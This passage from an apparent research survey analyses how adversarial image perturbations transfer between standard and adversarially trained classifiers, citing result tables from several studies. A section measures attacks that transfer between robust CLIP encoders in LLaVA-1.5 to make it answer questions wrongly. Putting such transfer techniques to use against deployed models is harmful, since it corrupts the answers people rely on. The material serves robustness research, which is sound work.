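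This result requires the source's weights on the weak features to be exactly zero. If the source instead gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of 0.001, its score averages 1.09 in favour of the correct label when the strong feature is right, and the 900 weak features contribute only 0.09 of that. The source's prediction still depends almost entirely on the strong feature. But an L-infinity attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which is the same for a weight of 0.001 as for a weight of 1, so the attacker moves every weak feature by the full 0.2 against the label.

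| Source | Attack | Standard target's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | L-infinity, 0.2 | 99.87% |
| Strong feature, plus 0.001 on each weak one | L-infinity, 0.2 | 0.13% |
| Strong feature, plus 0.001 on each weak one | L2, 6.0 | 99.76% |

The L2 budget in the last row equals the L2 size of the L-infinity perturbation. The L2 attack hardly transfers because it divides the budget across features in proportion to the gradient, so nearly all of it goes to the strong feature and each weak feature moves by only 0.006.

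The L-infinity perturbation in the second row doesn't fool its source. It lowers the source's average score from 1.09 to 0.71, which still gives the correct label. A study that counted only examples that fooled the source would record no transfer here, although the perturbation fools the target almost every time.

In real networks, many of a robust network's small gradients will have the wrong sign for a given target. If the signs match for only 60% of the weak features, the average moves by a fifth of the budget, and the target keeps 96.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.2. If the attacker raises the budget to 0.8 with the same signs, accuracy falls to 3.6%. Going from 4/255 to 16/255 is the same fourfold increase.

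In Tsipras and colleagues' linear model, adversarial training at a large enough radius removes the weak features completely, but deep networks probably keep some trace of them. Wang and colleagues found that the input gradients of robust networks cluster much more tightly around zero than those of standard networks. Their sensitivity maps treat any gradient below 0.00001 as zero, but PGD has no such threshold and moves pixels with these tiny gradients as far as the others.

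### A small training radius helps the attacker

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, varied the source's training radius and kept its architecture fixed. They used ten ImageNet ResNet-50s, one standard and nine adversarially trained with L2 radii from 0.01 to 5. Most of these radii are tiny for 224-by-224 colour images. An L2 change of 0.1, spread evenly over such an image, moves each colour value by about a fifteenth of one step on the 0–255 scale. A change of 1 moves each value by two-thirds of a step, and a change of 3 by about two steps.

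The attacks were targeted, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Springer and colleagues chose 1,000 images from 1,000 different classes and gave each a different wrong class as its goal. They ran 300 steps of an attack that combines momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. Its loss, the logit loss, rewards a higher raw score for the chosen label. An attack succeeded only if the target network returned that label, so the target's ordinary mistakes on clean images hardly affect the results:

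| Target | Standard source | Radius 0.1 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| NASNet-Large | 60.3% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

On VGG16, replacing the standard source with one of radius 0.1 almost doubled the success rate, but increasing the radius to 1 reversed part of that gain. Success rates also rose and then fell on the other convolutional networks. On DenseNet-121 and NASNet-Large, the source with radius 1 did worse than the standard one.

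Transfer to ViT and CLIP peaks at a larger source radius. The source with radius 1 worked better against both than the one with radius 0.1, and perturbations from the standard ResNet-50 barely transferred to either. ViT is a transformer, whereas the source is convolutional, and CLIP learned to match images with short descriptions instead of ImageNet labels.

Success kept falling as the radius rose above 1. A second experiment by Springer and colleagues puts numbers on a closely related decline. They altered one image, again within 16/255, until the source's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to a second image. They then gave both images to the target network and measured the cosine similarity of its own internal responses, averaged over 9,900 pairs:

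| Target | Standard source | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| NASNet-Large | 0.356 | 0.541 | 0.482 | 0.437 | 0.315 | 0.271 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

At a radius of 5, the similarity in VGG16 is back to its level with the standard source, and in NASNet-Large it is lower than with the standard source. The values are comparable only within a row. For example, CLIP's values are high even for the standard source, whose targeted attacks almost never worked on CLIP.

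Springer and colleagues suggest that a source network adversarially trained with a large perturbation radius does not use many of the non-robust features that standard target networks use, so an attack on the source does not change those features, as in the first row of the worked example.

The training radius at which success peaks also depends on the attack. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, success on VGG16 was 9.6% from the standard source, 59.4% at radius 0.1 and 69.3% at radius 1, so it was still rising where success with the logit loss had already passed its peak. Success kept rising in this way on eight of the ten targets under cross-entropy, but only on ViT and CLIP under the logit loss.

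### Why a slightly robust source can beat a standard one

The worked example explains the fall more easily than the rise. A standard source also relies on non-robust features, so it isn't obvious why a slightly robust source should be better at disturbing the non-robust features of other standard networks. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) offer an explanation based on what non-robust features respond to.

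Springer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of pattern that a non-robust feature might respond to. The first is an artefact of the dataset, which predicts the label but has nothing to do with the object's visible form. The second is a small part of a pattern that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They call features that respond to the second kind entangled with robust ones, and hypothesise that standard networks learn many of them.

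They tested this by training a network on non-robust features alone and examining it on images in which only robust features were useful:

1. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random new label and perturbed it slightly until a standard network returned that label. The robust features of the image still belonged to its old class, so they carried almost no information about the new label. A network trained on these images had to learn non-robust features.
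2. They took a test image and altered a second, randomly chosen image until a robust network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the first. The altered image received the first image's label, and only the robust network's features connected the two.
3. They measured how well the network from step 1 classified the images from step 2.

Accuracy was between 21% and 23% when the robust network in step 2 was trained with an L2 radius from 1/16 to 1. If the non-robust features had been unrelated artefacts, accuracy would have been 10%, the chance level.

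One weakness is that the perturbations in step 1 might carry a little robust information about the new labels. As a control, Springer and colleagues replaced the random labels with a fixed exchange of classes, giving every image in a class the same new label. The images' original robust features were then consistently paired with a wrong label, which should have pushed accuracy below chance. Accuracy was instead 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the chance level of 10%, and 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, about twice the chance level of 11%. The control therefore supports the hypothesis, more convincingly on ImageNet, but doesn't show that most non-robust features are entangled.

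Entanglement would explain the rise in transfer. Many small details can help identify a dog, and two standard networks may learn different ones. A slightly robust network has to respond to somewhat larger patterns, each containing several of those details, so a perturbation that changes one of these patterns also disturbs details that many different standard networks use.

The worked example illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose two standard classifiers each average a different half of the 900 weak features. Each has 98.3% accuracy, and a perturbation computed on one doesn't affect the other. An L-infinity attack on a source with small positive weights on all 900 features moves every feature, which reduces both classifiers' accuracy to 1.7%.

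Springer and colleagues ran another experiment that fits this account, building test images as in step 2 but from networks with different training radii. A separately trained standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of the images built from another standard network's features, 79.9% of those built from a network with radius 1/16, and 56.3% of those built from a network with radius 1. The standard network thus had more in common with a slightly robust network than with another standard one.

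The transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 used plain PGD with an L2 budget of 2, four times the usual one. Untargeted success rose only slightly with the source's radius, peaked near 1/16 and then declined. Targeted attacks mostly failed from the standard source but became much more successful at about the same radius. Targeted attacks probably require the source and target networks to share more features, because they have to make the target network respond as it would to a particular class, while an untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing a few fragile features.

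### Opposite results with untargeted attacks

Djilani and colleagues found strongly robust sources much worse than standard ones. They attacked a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255, using two wide ResNet-101s as sources. One was a standard network. The other was the most robust network on RobustBench whose architecture supported every attack they wanted to run. Averaged over eleven attacks, success was 35.19 percentage points lower with robust sources. The table gives five of the attacks that use a single source:

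| Attack | Standard source | Robust source |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum (MI) | 51.6% | 16.0% |
| Random resizing (DI) | 66.0% | 15.3% |
| Gradient smoothing (TI) | 41.5% | 8.5% |
| GHOST, which randomly varies connections in the source | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| LGV | 87.4% | 81.3% |

Random resizing raised the standard source's success well above that of momentum alone, but did not help the robust source. LGV is the only attack in the table for which the robust source came close to the standard one. Djilani and colleagues suspected that LGV's extra training weakens a robust source, and their test confirmed it. All ten copies of the robust network collected during LGV's training had 0% robust accuracy, so the 81.3% comes from a source that was no longer robust. The versions made by GHOST kept 51.5% robust accuracy on average.

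Djilani and colleagues contrast their result with that of Springer and colleagues, but acknowledge that they themselves studied extremely robust networks rather than mildly robust ones. The findings are compatible, since the largest gains in Springer and colleagues' 2021 experiments came from networks trained with perturbation radii far smaller than those used for today's leading robust networks.

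Awad and colleagues' results conflict more directly, because they found that adversarially trained sources worked better than standard ones even for untargeted attacks on standard targets. Their sources were standard and adversarially trained versions of four small architectures, and their targets were eight larger architectures. They used an attack called momentum integrated gradients (MIG) with a budget of 16/255. At each step, MIG averages the source's gradients over 20 versions of the image, from almost black to full brightness. It then multiplies the average by the pixel values, adds momentum and moves each pixel according to the sign of the result.

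The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered ImageNet images, so lower figures mean stronger transfer:

| | Standard targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sources | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust sources | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Replacing standard sources with robust ones lowered the standard targets' accuracy by 6.3 points. The drop was even larger for robust targets, but the two columns are hard to compare. Awad and colleagues' 36 adversarially trained networks classify only 50% to 72% of clean images correctly, so many of the errors in the right-hand column would have occurred without any attack. This doesn't affect the 6.3-point difference, because both figures come from the same standard targets.

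Awad and colleagues used robust source networks that were weak by current standards. They trained the four networks at 2/255, an eighth of the 16/255 attack budget. Under white-box PGD, the networks kept between 26% and 35% accuracy at 2/255, and between 7% and 14% at 4/255. The attack budget was therefore far outside the range in which the training had any effect.

These sources may not be at the peak that Springer and colleagues found. An L-infinity radius of 2/255 allows an L2 change of up to about 3, and in the 2021 experiments transfer was already declining at an L2 radius of 3, though the norms and training methods differ too much for an exact match. A source beyond the peak can still transfer better than a standard one. With the logit loss, the source with radius 1 beat the standard source on eight of ten targets.

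Awad and colleagues attribute the advantage to the parts of the image each kind of network relies on. In their example, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 responded mainly to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version responded to feather texture and patches of background. Changes to the bird's body should affect more networks than changes to textures that one network relies on. A few example images can illustrate this mechanism but not establish it, though the mechanism is consistent with the tests on people described earlier.

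They also found exceptions, in which perturbations from standard sources transferred well to larger networks of the same family, such as from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 or from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. This may help explain why Djilani and colleagues' standard source did so well, since it and its target were both ResNets.

### The same networks at small and large budgets

Wang and colleagues provide the best explanation of the conflict, because they tested the same robust networks at both budgets. They warn that the usual budget of 16/255 can spoil the picture, which makes an untargeted attack seem to transfer better than it does. Researchers may also attribute transfer to similar architectures when it depends on similar training.

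Their main test is therefore an untargeted attack at 4/255. They also run targeted attacks, because general damage to an image is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label. They compare standard and robust networks with the same architecture to separate the effects of training from those of architecture. Each test uses 500 images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. Plain PGD takes ten steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget.

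At 4/255, the success rates given earlier for plain PGD were 5.6% from a robust to a standard ResNet-50 and 0.4% in the opposite direction. The 5.6% rate is low compared with a white-box attack, which fools the standard network on every image, but it is not unusually low for this attack and budget. Plain PGD averaged only 2.8% between standard networks of different designs. These figures don't show whether robust or standard networks are better sources, because the targets differ.

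Attacks designed to transfer work better from standard networks than from robust ones. OPS, the strongest in the comparison, transforms the input image. It raised the average success rate between standard architectures from 2.8% to 14.3%, but succeeded only 2.2% of the time from the robust to the standard ResNet-50. One likely reason is that OPS is a poor attack on the robust source, which it fooled on 13.4% of images, compared with 32.2% for plain PGD. Across all seven attacks, robust-to-standard success stayed between 1.4% and 6.4%.

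The results at 16/255 are very different:

| Source | Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | PGD | white-box | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | OPS | white-box | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Standard ConvNeXt-B | OPS | 97.2% | white-box | 92.8% | 96.6% |
| Robust Swin-B | PGD | 79.0% | 68.0% | 71.4% | 95.6% |

Plain PGD on the robust Swin-B fooled the four standard target networks on 78.5% of images on average, compared with 6.2% from the standard ResNet-50. This high transfer rate depended on the larger perturbation budget. At 4/255, Wang and colleagues found that PGD transferred only weakly from all their robust networks, including this Swin-B, to standard ones.

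An attacker with a good transfer method may not need a robust source, even at 16/255. OPS on a standard ConvNeXt-B had a higher success rate than PGD on the robust Swin-B against each of the three targets tested with both.

Wang and colleagues take the 78.5% as a sign that the usual test exaggerates transfer. The perturbation's size can't be the whole explanation, though. PGD on the standard ResNet-50 had the same budget and rarely fooled any network other than its source, so the perturbation's pattern must matter too. At 16/255, a perturbation from a robust source can contain much more of the recognisable structure described in the previous section. It may hide or replace parts of the object that standard networks also use.

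The perturbation could merely degrade the image, or it could add evidence for another class. Targeted attacks can distinguish between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report targeted transfer to standard networks only from a standard source, where PGD scored 0% at 16/255 and OPS averaged 11.7%. Springer and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. With the same budget, perturbations from their source with radius 1 made VGG16 return the chosen label on 62.4% of images. Random damage wouldn't do that for a thousand different labels, so these perturbations must contain patterns that VGG16 associates with the chosen class. These experiments don't test whether this also holds for a source as robust as the Swin-B.

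Wang and colleagues also offer an explanation for why perturbations transfer better from robust to standard networks than in the other direction. Robust networks are sensitive to changes in a few compact regions around the object, and standard networks are sensitive to changes there too. Perturbations made using a standard network are spread over many regions where changes have little effect on a robust network. The much larger gradients of standard target networks, described earlier, would produce the same asymmetry, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

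### Which factors researchers have isolated

Several of these experiments change one factor at a time, or nearly so:

| Factor | Comparison | Success on standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Training radius | Springer and colleagues, targeted attacks on VGG16 at 16/255 | 40.0% at radius 0, 78.8% at 0.1, 62.4% at 1 |
| Attack budget | Wang and colleagues, PGD on a robust Swin-B | Weak at 4/255, 78.5% at 16/255 |
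| Attack method | Springer and colleagues, standard source against VGG16 | 9.6% with cross-entropy, 40.0% with the logit loss |
| Source architecture | Wang and colleagues, OPS against Swin-B at 16/255 | 67.2% from ResNet-50, 96.6% from ConvNeXt-B |
| Standard or robust training | Djilani and colleagues, MI at 4/255 from a wide ResNet-101 | 51.6% standard, 16.0% robust |

Newer architectures usually come with newer training methods, so the comparison of architectures is the hardest to interpret. The comparison of training radii is the most informative, but it covers only ResNet-50 source models trained with L2 perturbations.

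How a study counts successful transfers matters less than these factors when two sources attack the same targets, because the targets' errors on clean images raise both rates. It can matter a lot if the study counts only examples that first fooled the source. PGD at 4/255 fooled Wang and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 on only 32.2% of images. If only those images were counted, the transfer rate from this model to the standard ResNet-50 could rise from 5.6% to as much as 17%. The rate for a standard source would stay the same because PGD fools it on every image.

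Djilani and colleagues and Awad and colleagues got conflicting results, but their studies differed in almost all of these factors. One used a small budget and a strongly robust source, while the other used a large budget and weakly robust sources. They also used different attacks and architectures. The budget is the most likely main cause, because it changed the results so much for a single robust Swin-B. Springer and colleagues varied budget and radius together, but their smallest budget was 8/255 and their largest radius was 5 in L2. None of these studies tests L-infinity-trained sources at several radii against the same standard targets at budgets from 4/255 upwards, so the budget at which a strongly robust source overtakes a standard one is unknown. They also don't compare L2 and L-infinity attacks from the same robust source, which would show whether sign steps on tiny gradients matter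 as much in real networks as in the worked example.

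## How well do attacks transfer between robust models trained for the same threat model?

On ImageNet, a perturbation of size 4/255 computed on one robust network fools another robust network on about 6% of images. Perturbations from standard networks fool it much less often, while a white-box attack succeeds about five times as often. Transfer is strongest between robust networks that share a training recipe or starting weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the transfer comes from robustness alone.

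### Four robust networks at 4/255

Wang and colleagues attacked four robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, each with a different architecture. They ran plain PGD at 4/255 on each network and tried the results on the other three:

| Robust source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | – | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | – | 5.4% |
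| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | – |
| White-box attack on the target | 32.2% | 14.2% | 42.0% | 32.4% |

The twelve transfer rates average 5.8%. They depend heavily on how vulnerable the target is in the first place, and the normalised transfer rate corrects for this. It is highest from Swin-B to ViT-B and lowest from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B:

$$\frac{13.6\%}{42.0\%}\approx 0.32 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.4\%}{14.2\%}\approx 0.10$$

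The average over all twelve pairs is 0.18.

These figures can support opposite conclusions. The comparison with a standard source suggests that robust models share a weakness. PGD on a standard ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on two of 500 images (0.4%), while PGD on each of the three robust sources fooled it on about 35 of the 500, although none of them has its architecture. All the perturbations had the same budget, so the robust ResNet-50 isn't easily fooled by just any perturbation of that size.

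On average, the target models still classified 94% of the altered images correctly. Even in the pairing where transfer worked best, the transferred attack succeeded only a third as often as the white-box attack.

Normalising also changes the comparison with standard targets. Attacks made on the robust ResNet-50 fooled its standard counterpart on 5.6% of images, close to the average rate between robust networks. But white-box PGD fools the standard network every time, so the normalised rate is only 0.06.

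Wang and colleagues' subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, is too strong for these classifiers. It better fits their results on purification, a defence that cleans an image before a standard classifier receives it. Attacks computed through one purifier succeeded on 80.4% of images on average. However, the source and target shared a standard classifier, and the perturbations fooled it on 87.6% of images without a purifier.

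The normalised rates also depend on the strength of the white-box attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ten-step PGD fooled the robust ConvNeXt-B on 14.2% of images, while in Djilani and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack fooled a ConvNeXt-B from the same developers on 28.0%. Part of the gap arises because Wang and colleagues kept only images that all their networks classified correctly, which are probably easier to classify. A stronger white-box attack would still lower the normalised rates.

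ConvNeXt-B is the hardest of the four networks to fool, but it works well as a source of attacks. Its perturbations fooled the other three on 6.4% of images on average, almost half as often as they fooled ConvNeXt-B itself. OPS, the attack that transforms the input image, fooled the other three more often than ConvNeXt-B, on an average of 7.7% of images compared with 4.4%.

OPS averaged 5.9% over the twelve pairs, about the same as plain PGD, although it did far better than PGD between standard networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that transfer between robust networks comes from the networks' similarity and doesn't need a specially designed attack. That holds at 4/255, but at 16/255 OPS averaged 48.5% and PGD 37.2%, so attack design made a difference again. PGD's average normalised rate also rose, from 0.18 to 0.43.

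ViT-B and Swin-B, the pair with the highest normalised rate, come from the same 2022 paper on adversarial training for transformers. Each was also the best source of attacks on the other, though only narrowly when Swin-B was the target. The other two networks are convolutional and come from two other groups, so the table can't show whether attacks transfer well between the transformers because of their shared training recipe or their similar architecture.

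Architecture affects transfer in general. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) used transfer to measure the similarity of 69 architectures. Changing the architecture affected this similarity more than changing the random starting weights or training settings such as the learning rate. This may be one reason Mądry and colleagues' two wide CIFAR-10 networks, which shared design and training, had a much higher ratio of transfer damage to white-box damage (62%).

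### Replacing a standard source with a robust one

Djilani and colleagues ran a more direct test. They attacked the same robust targets at 4/255, first from a standard wide ResNet-101 and then from a robust one. For BASES, which combines several sources, they replaced ten standard networks with two robust ones. The table gives success rates before and after the change, with AutoAttack as the white-box comparison:

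| Robust target | Momentum (MI) | GHOST | BASES | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.0% → 12.4% | 1.1% → 14.2% | 2.4% → 12.0% | 50.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.6% → 9.7% | 0.5% → 9.2% | 1.2% → 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Swin-L | 0.5% → 8.9% | 0.5% → 8.2% | 1.3% → 12.6% | 26.0% |
| Mixed robust and standard network | 2.0% → 7.6% | 1.7% → 6.7% | 4.8% → 11.8% | 25.5% |

With robust sources, GHOST's success rate against Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%, and BASES's rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. The new rates are 0.31 and 0.48 times AutoAttack's, respectively. No robust source raised the success rate on Swin-L above 12.55%, so the attacks still failed on most images. Over all attacks and robust targets, the average gain was 6.42 percentage points.

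BASES queries the target, so its result doesn't measure transfer alone. The result may also depend on similarity between the models, because one of the two robust sources was a Swin-B from the group that made the Swin-L target, and the group trained both with the same combination of pretraining, data augmentation and adversarial training. GHOST used only the wide ResNet-101, which comes from a different group, so its fifteenfold increase doesn't depend on that connection.

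Results on the other targets give a rough idea of how much the Swin-B helped. ConvNeXt-L also comes from the same group, and the mixed network builds on that group's methods. On these two and Swin-L, BASES beat the single-source momentum attack by 2.4 to 4.2 points. On ResNet-18, which another group trained, BASES did slightly worse than the momentum attack. This difference would be expected if a shared recipe makes transfer easier, but it could also arise because ResNet-18 is closer in design to the wide ResNet-101 that both attacks used.

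LGV serves as a control because it starts from the same robust wide ResNet-101 as GHOST, but its extra training destroys the network's robustness before the attack begins. Its success rate against Swin-L rose only from 1.10% to 1.57%. The source therefore had to be robust when the attacker computed the perturbation; the right architecture and a robust starting point weren't enough.

Gradient smoothing had slightly improved attacks from standard sources on robust targets, but it weakened attacks from the robust source. From that source, attacks with only random resizing fooled Swin-L on 8.7% of images, and adding smoothing reduced this to 6.8%. A robust network's gradient already follows broad structures in the image, so smoothing probably removes useful detail.

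### Adversarial sensitivity maps

If robust networks share weaknesses, their gradients should point in similar directions. Wang and colleagues tested this with the sensitivity maps described earlier, which keep only the sign of each gradient value and set very small values to zero. Since the maps contain only 1, −1 and 0, the cosine between two of them comes down to counting:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{n_{\text{same}}-n_{\text{opposite}}}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B}}$$

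Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of non-zero entries in the two maps, n_same is the number of places where both maps have the same non-zero sign, and n_opposite is the number where their signs differ. Suppose each map marks 100 colour values as sensitive, and 60 of these are the same in both. If the signs match at 45 and differ at 15, the similarity is 30/100, or 0.3. If the signs matched at only half of the 60, the similarity would be zero. A positive score means that the maps overlap and that, at most of the shared values, they give the same direction of change.

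If neither map contains zeros, the similarity is the share of matching signs minus the share of opposite ones, so a similarity of 0.2 would mean that 60% of the signs match. The factor 2a − 1 in the linear formula for L-infinity attacks is the same difference, except that it gives more weight to pixels where the target's gradient is large.

As noted earlier, the similarity was clearly positive only between robust networks. The normalised transfer rates had the same pattern.

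Setting small gradients to zero makes the comparison slightly unfair, because robust networks have smaller gradients and so more of their entries become zero. If a robust network's map has a quarter as many non-zero entries as a standard network's, their similarity can't exceed 0.5 even if every sign matches. This can exaggerate the difference between the pairings, but they would still differ without it.

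Djilani and colleagues reached the same conclusion without a threshold. They averaged the cosine similarity between the full gradients of each source and target over 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of robust targets aligned more closely with those of robust sources than with those of standard ones, even when the robust networks differed greatly in size and architecture.

Gradient similarity doesn't fully determine transfer, though. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved copies of standard CIFAR-10 networks throughout training and used each copy to generate attacks on other networks. Copies from the middle of training were much better sources than the finished networks. With an iterative attack from one ResNet-18 to another, the best intermediate copy reduced the target's accuracy to 2.2%, compared with 22.4% for the finished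 source. Gradient similarity often stayed high after transfer had begun to weaken. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the part of the effect that gradient similarity doesn't explain to the loss becoming more sharply curved as training continues, which can trap an attack at a peak specific to the source.

In a repeat of the experiment with two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, stopping the source model's training early no longer helped, possibly because adversarial training already keeps the loss smooth.

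### Does robust training make networks alike?

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) argue in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that robust training constrains networks so strongly that different architectures learn similar internal features. If so, robust networks should generally share weaknesses.

The usual way to measure the similarity of two networks is to give them the same photographs and check whether their internal responses vary together, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine ImageNet architectures scored 0.67 on average. But *a better index of similarity*, Jones's explanation of the method, shows how such a score can mislead. Suppose one network recognises cats by their ears and another by their tails. Cats usually have both, so the two networks respond to the same photographs and seem similar even though they use different features.

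Jones and colleagues separated such features with image inversion, the technique Springer and colleagues used to build their test images. Inverting a photograph of a cat through the network that detects only tails, starting from a picture of a toucan, produces a toucan with a cat's tail. The network that detects ears doesn't respond to this image as a cat. Similarity between standard architectures was much lower on inverted images, and it increased as the networks became more robust.

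Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed a similar measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They trained two kinds of ResNet and two kinds of VGG network on CIFAR-10, each with two random seeds. Adversarially trained networks of different architectures ignored many of the same changes to an image. Similarity dropped when one network had standard training and the other adversarial training, and attack transfer also drops between such networks.

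Factors other than robustness could also make these networks alike. They learn from the same images, and a single research group often trains all of them in the same way. Shared data can't explain everything, because the standard networks in these studies shared it too and were less alike. Shared starting weights are also an unlikely explanation in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, which used different random seeds. It is harder to rule out the shared training procedure.

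Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested how general the effect is by comparing networks with L2 training radii from 0 to 3 on four measures of internal similarity. On ImageNet, where all the networks came from one research group, similarity rose with robustness on all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where Klabunde et al. trained most of the networks themselves, only one measure rose significantly when the networks were given ordinary images. The effect therefore depends on the dataset, and having one group train all the networks doesn't guarantee it.

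Similarity measured on inverted images rose with robustness on every dataset. These images are the better guide to transfer because each is a perturbation made on one network and tested on another. However, the inversions have no fixed perturbation budget, so they are closer to attacks at 16/255 or above than to attacks at 4/255.

Klabunde and colleagues also found that different networks gave the same label to ordinary images less often as robustness increased, even on ImageNet, where their internal responses became more alike. To find out why, they took the ImageNet networks trained with a radius of 3 and replaced each final layer with a new one trained on the same internal features. The networks then gave the same label more often, although the new layers were less accurate. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how the original final layers turned similar features into labels.

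This might help explain why robust networks can have aligned gradients even though attacks made on one fool another on only about 6% of images. A perturbation could change both networks' internal features in a similar way but change the predicted class in only one of them. None of these experiments tests that directly.

### Robust vision encoders

Transfer was much stronger between robust versions of CLIP. Wang and colleagues tested them in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. Its vision encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, a small network called a projector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Wang and colleagues changed only the encoder, using the original CLIP and three adversarially trained versions: FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP.

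They changed the image but not the question, again at 4/255, and counted an attack as successful if the system gave a wrong answer to a question it had previously answered correctly:

| Source encoder | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | – | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | – | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | – |
| White-box attack on the target | 35.0% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 12.8% |

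The average success rate between robust encoders was 8.2%, only slightly higher than between the ImageNet classifiers. But white-box attacks on these encoders rarely succeed either, so the average normalised rate is 0.61, more than three times the classifiers' rate. From FARE to SimCLIP it is 0.91, so an attacker with access to FARE does almost as well against SimCLIP as one with access to SimCLIP itself.

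These encoders are not independent. All of them use the ViT-L/14 architecture, and the papers that introduced FARE and SimCLIP describe both methods as adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP. Wang and colleagues don't state which weights the three robust encoders started from, but they almost certainly started from the same CLIP weights, or at least learned to imitate the same outputs, because they work with a fixed projector built for CLIP. An encoder trained from scratch would represent images by quite different numbers, which that projector couldn't use.

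Shared weights alone don't produce the transfer. If FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP all began as CLIP, CLIP is related to each of them too, yet perturbations made on CLIP fooled them on at most 0.6% of questions. The common language model doesn't explain the transfer either, because CLIP used the same one. Adversarial training is necessary, as it was in the LGV comparison, but the common origin probably makes transfer much stronger than it would be between unrelated robust encoders.

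The training method also seems to matter. FARE and SimCLIP use unsupervised fine-tuning, while TeCoA learns from labelled images. Attacks transfer between FARE and SimCLIP at normalised rates of 0.86 and 0.91, compared with 0.43 to 0.51 for pairs that include TeCoA.

At a budget of 16/255, perturbations made on CLIP still fooled the robust encoders on less than 1% of questions. Those made on TeCoA fooled SimCLIP on 34.8%, slightly more than the white-box attack on SimCLIP (33.2%). At that budget, an attack made on one of these related robust encoders works practically as well on another as a white-box attack does. PGD transferred less well between the unrelated ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B classifiers, reaching only about a third of the white-box rate.

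## What happens when two robust models were trained against different threat models?

Few experiments have measured how well attacks transfer between networks trained for different threat models. In the clearest one, attacks transferred better than they did from a standard network, though probably less well than between networks trained for the same threat model. A network that withstands one kind of perturbation may fail almost completely against a white-box attack of another kind, but this doesn't mean that attacks transfer easily between networks trained for different kinds.

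Suppose network A has had adversarial training with an L-infinity radius of 8/255, and network B with an L2 radius of 0.5. Three questions are easy to confuse:

- Does A withstand a white-box attack limited in L2? This concerns a single network and involves no transfer.
- Does an adversarial example computed on A fool B? The attacker can use either norm on A, so the answer may depend on the attack as well as on the two networks.
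- What changes if both networks were trained for the same norm but with different radii?

The word "transfer" is also confusing. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) use it to mean that robustness to one kind of attack carries over to another. They attacked each network directly and did not test whether adversarial examples made for one network fooled another.

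### How the norms overlap

If an attacker moves each of n colour values by at most ε, the L2 length of the perturbation is at most ε√n. The common budgets compare as follows:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values per image | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| L-infinity budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Greatest L2 length within that budget | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| Common L2 training radius | 0.5 | 3 |
| Greatest length divided by that radius | 3.5 | 2.0 |
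| L-infinity budget that always stays within the L2 radius | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255 |

Neither CIFAR-10 budget contains the other. An L-infinity attack can produce perturbations with a much larger L2 length than those used to train network B. An L2 attack of 0.5 can also exceed the 8/255 limit used to train network A, for example by changing up to 254 of the 3,072 colour values by slightly more than that limit.

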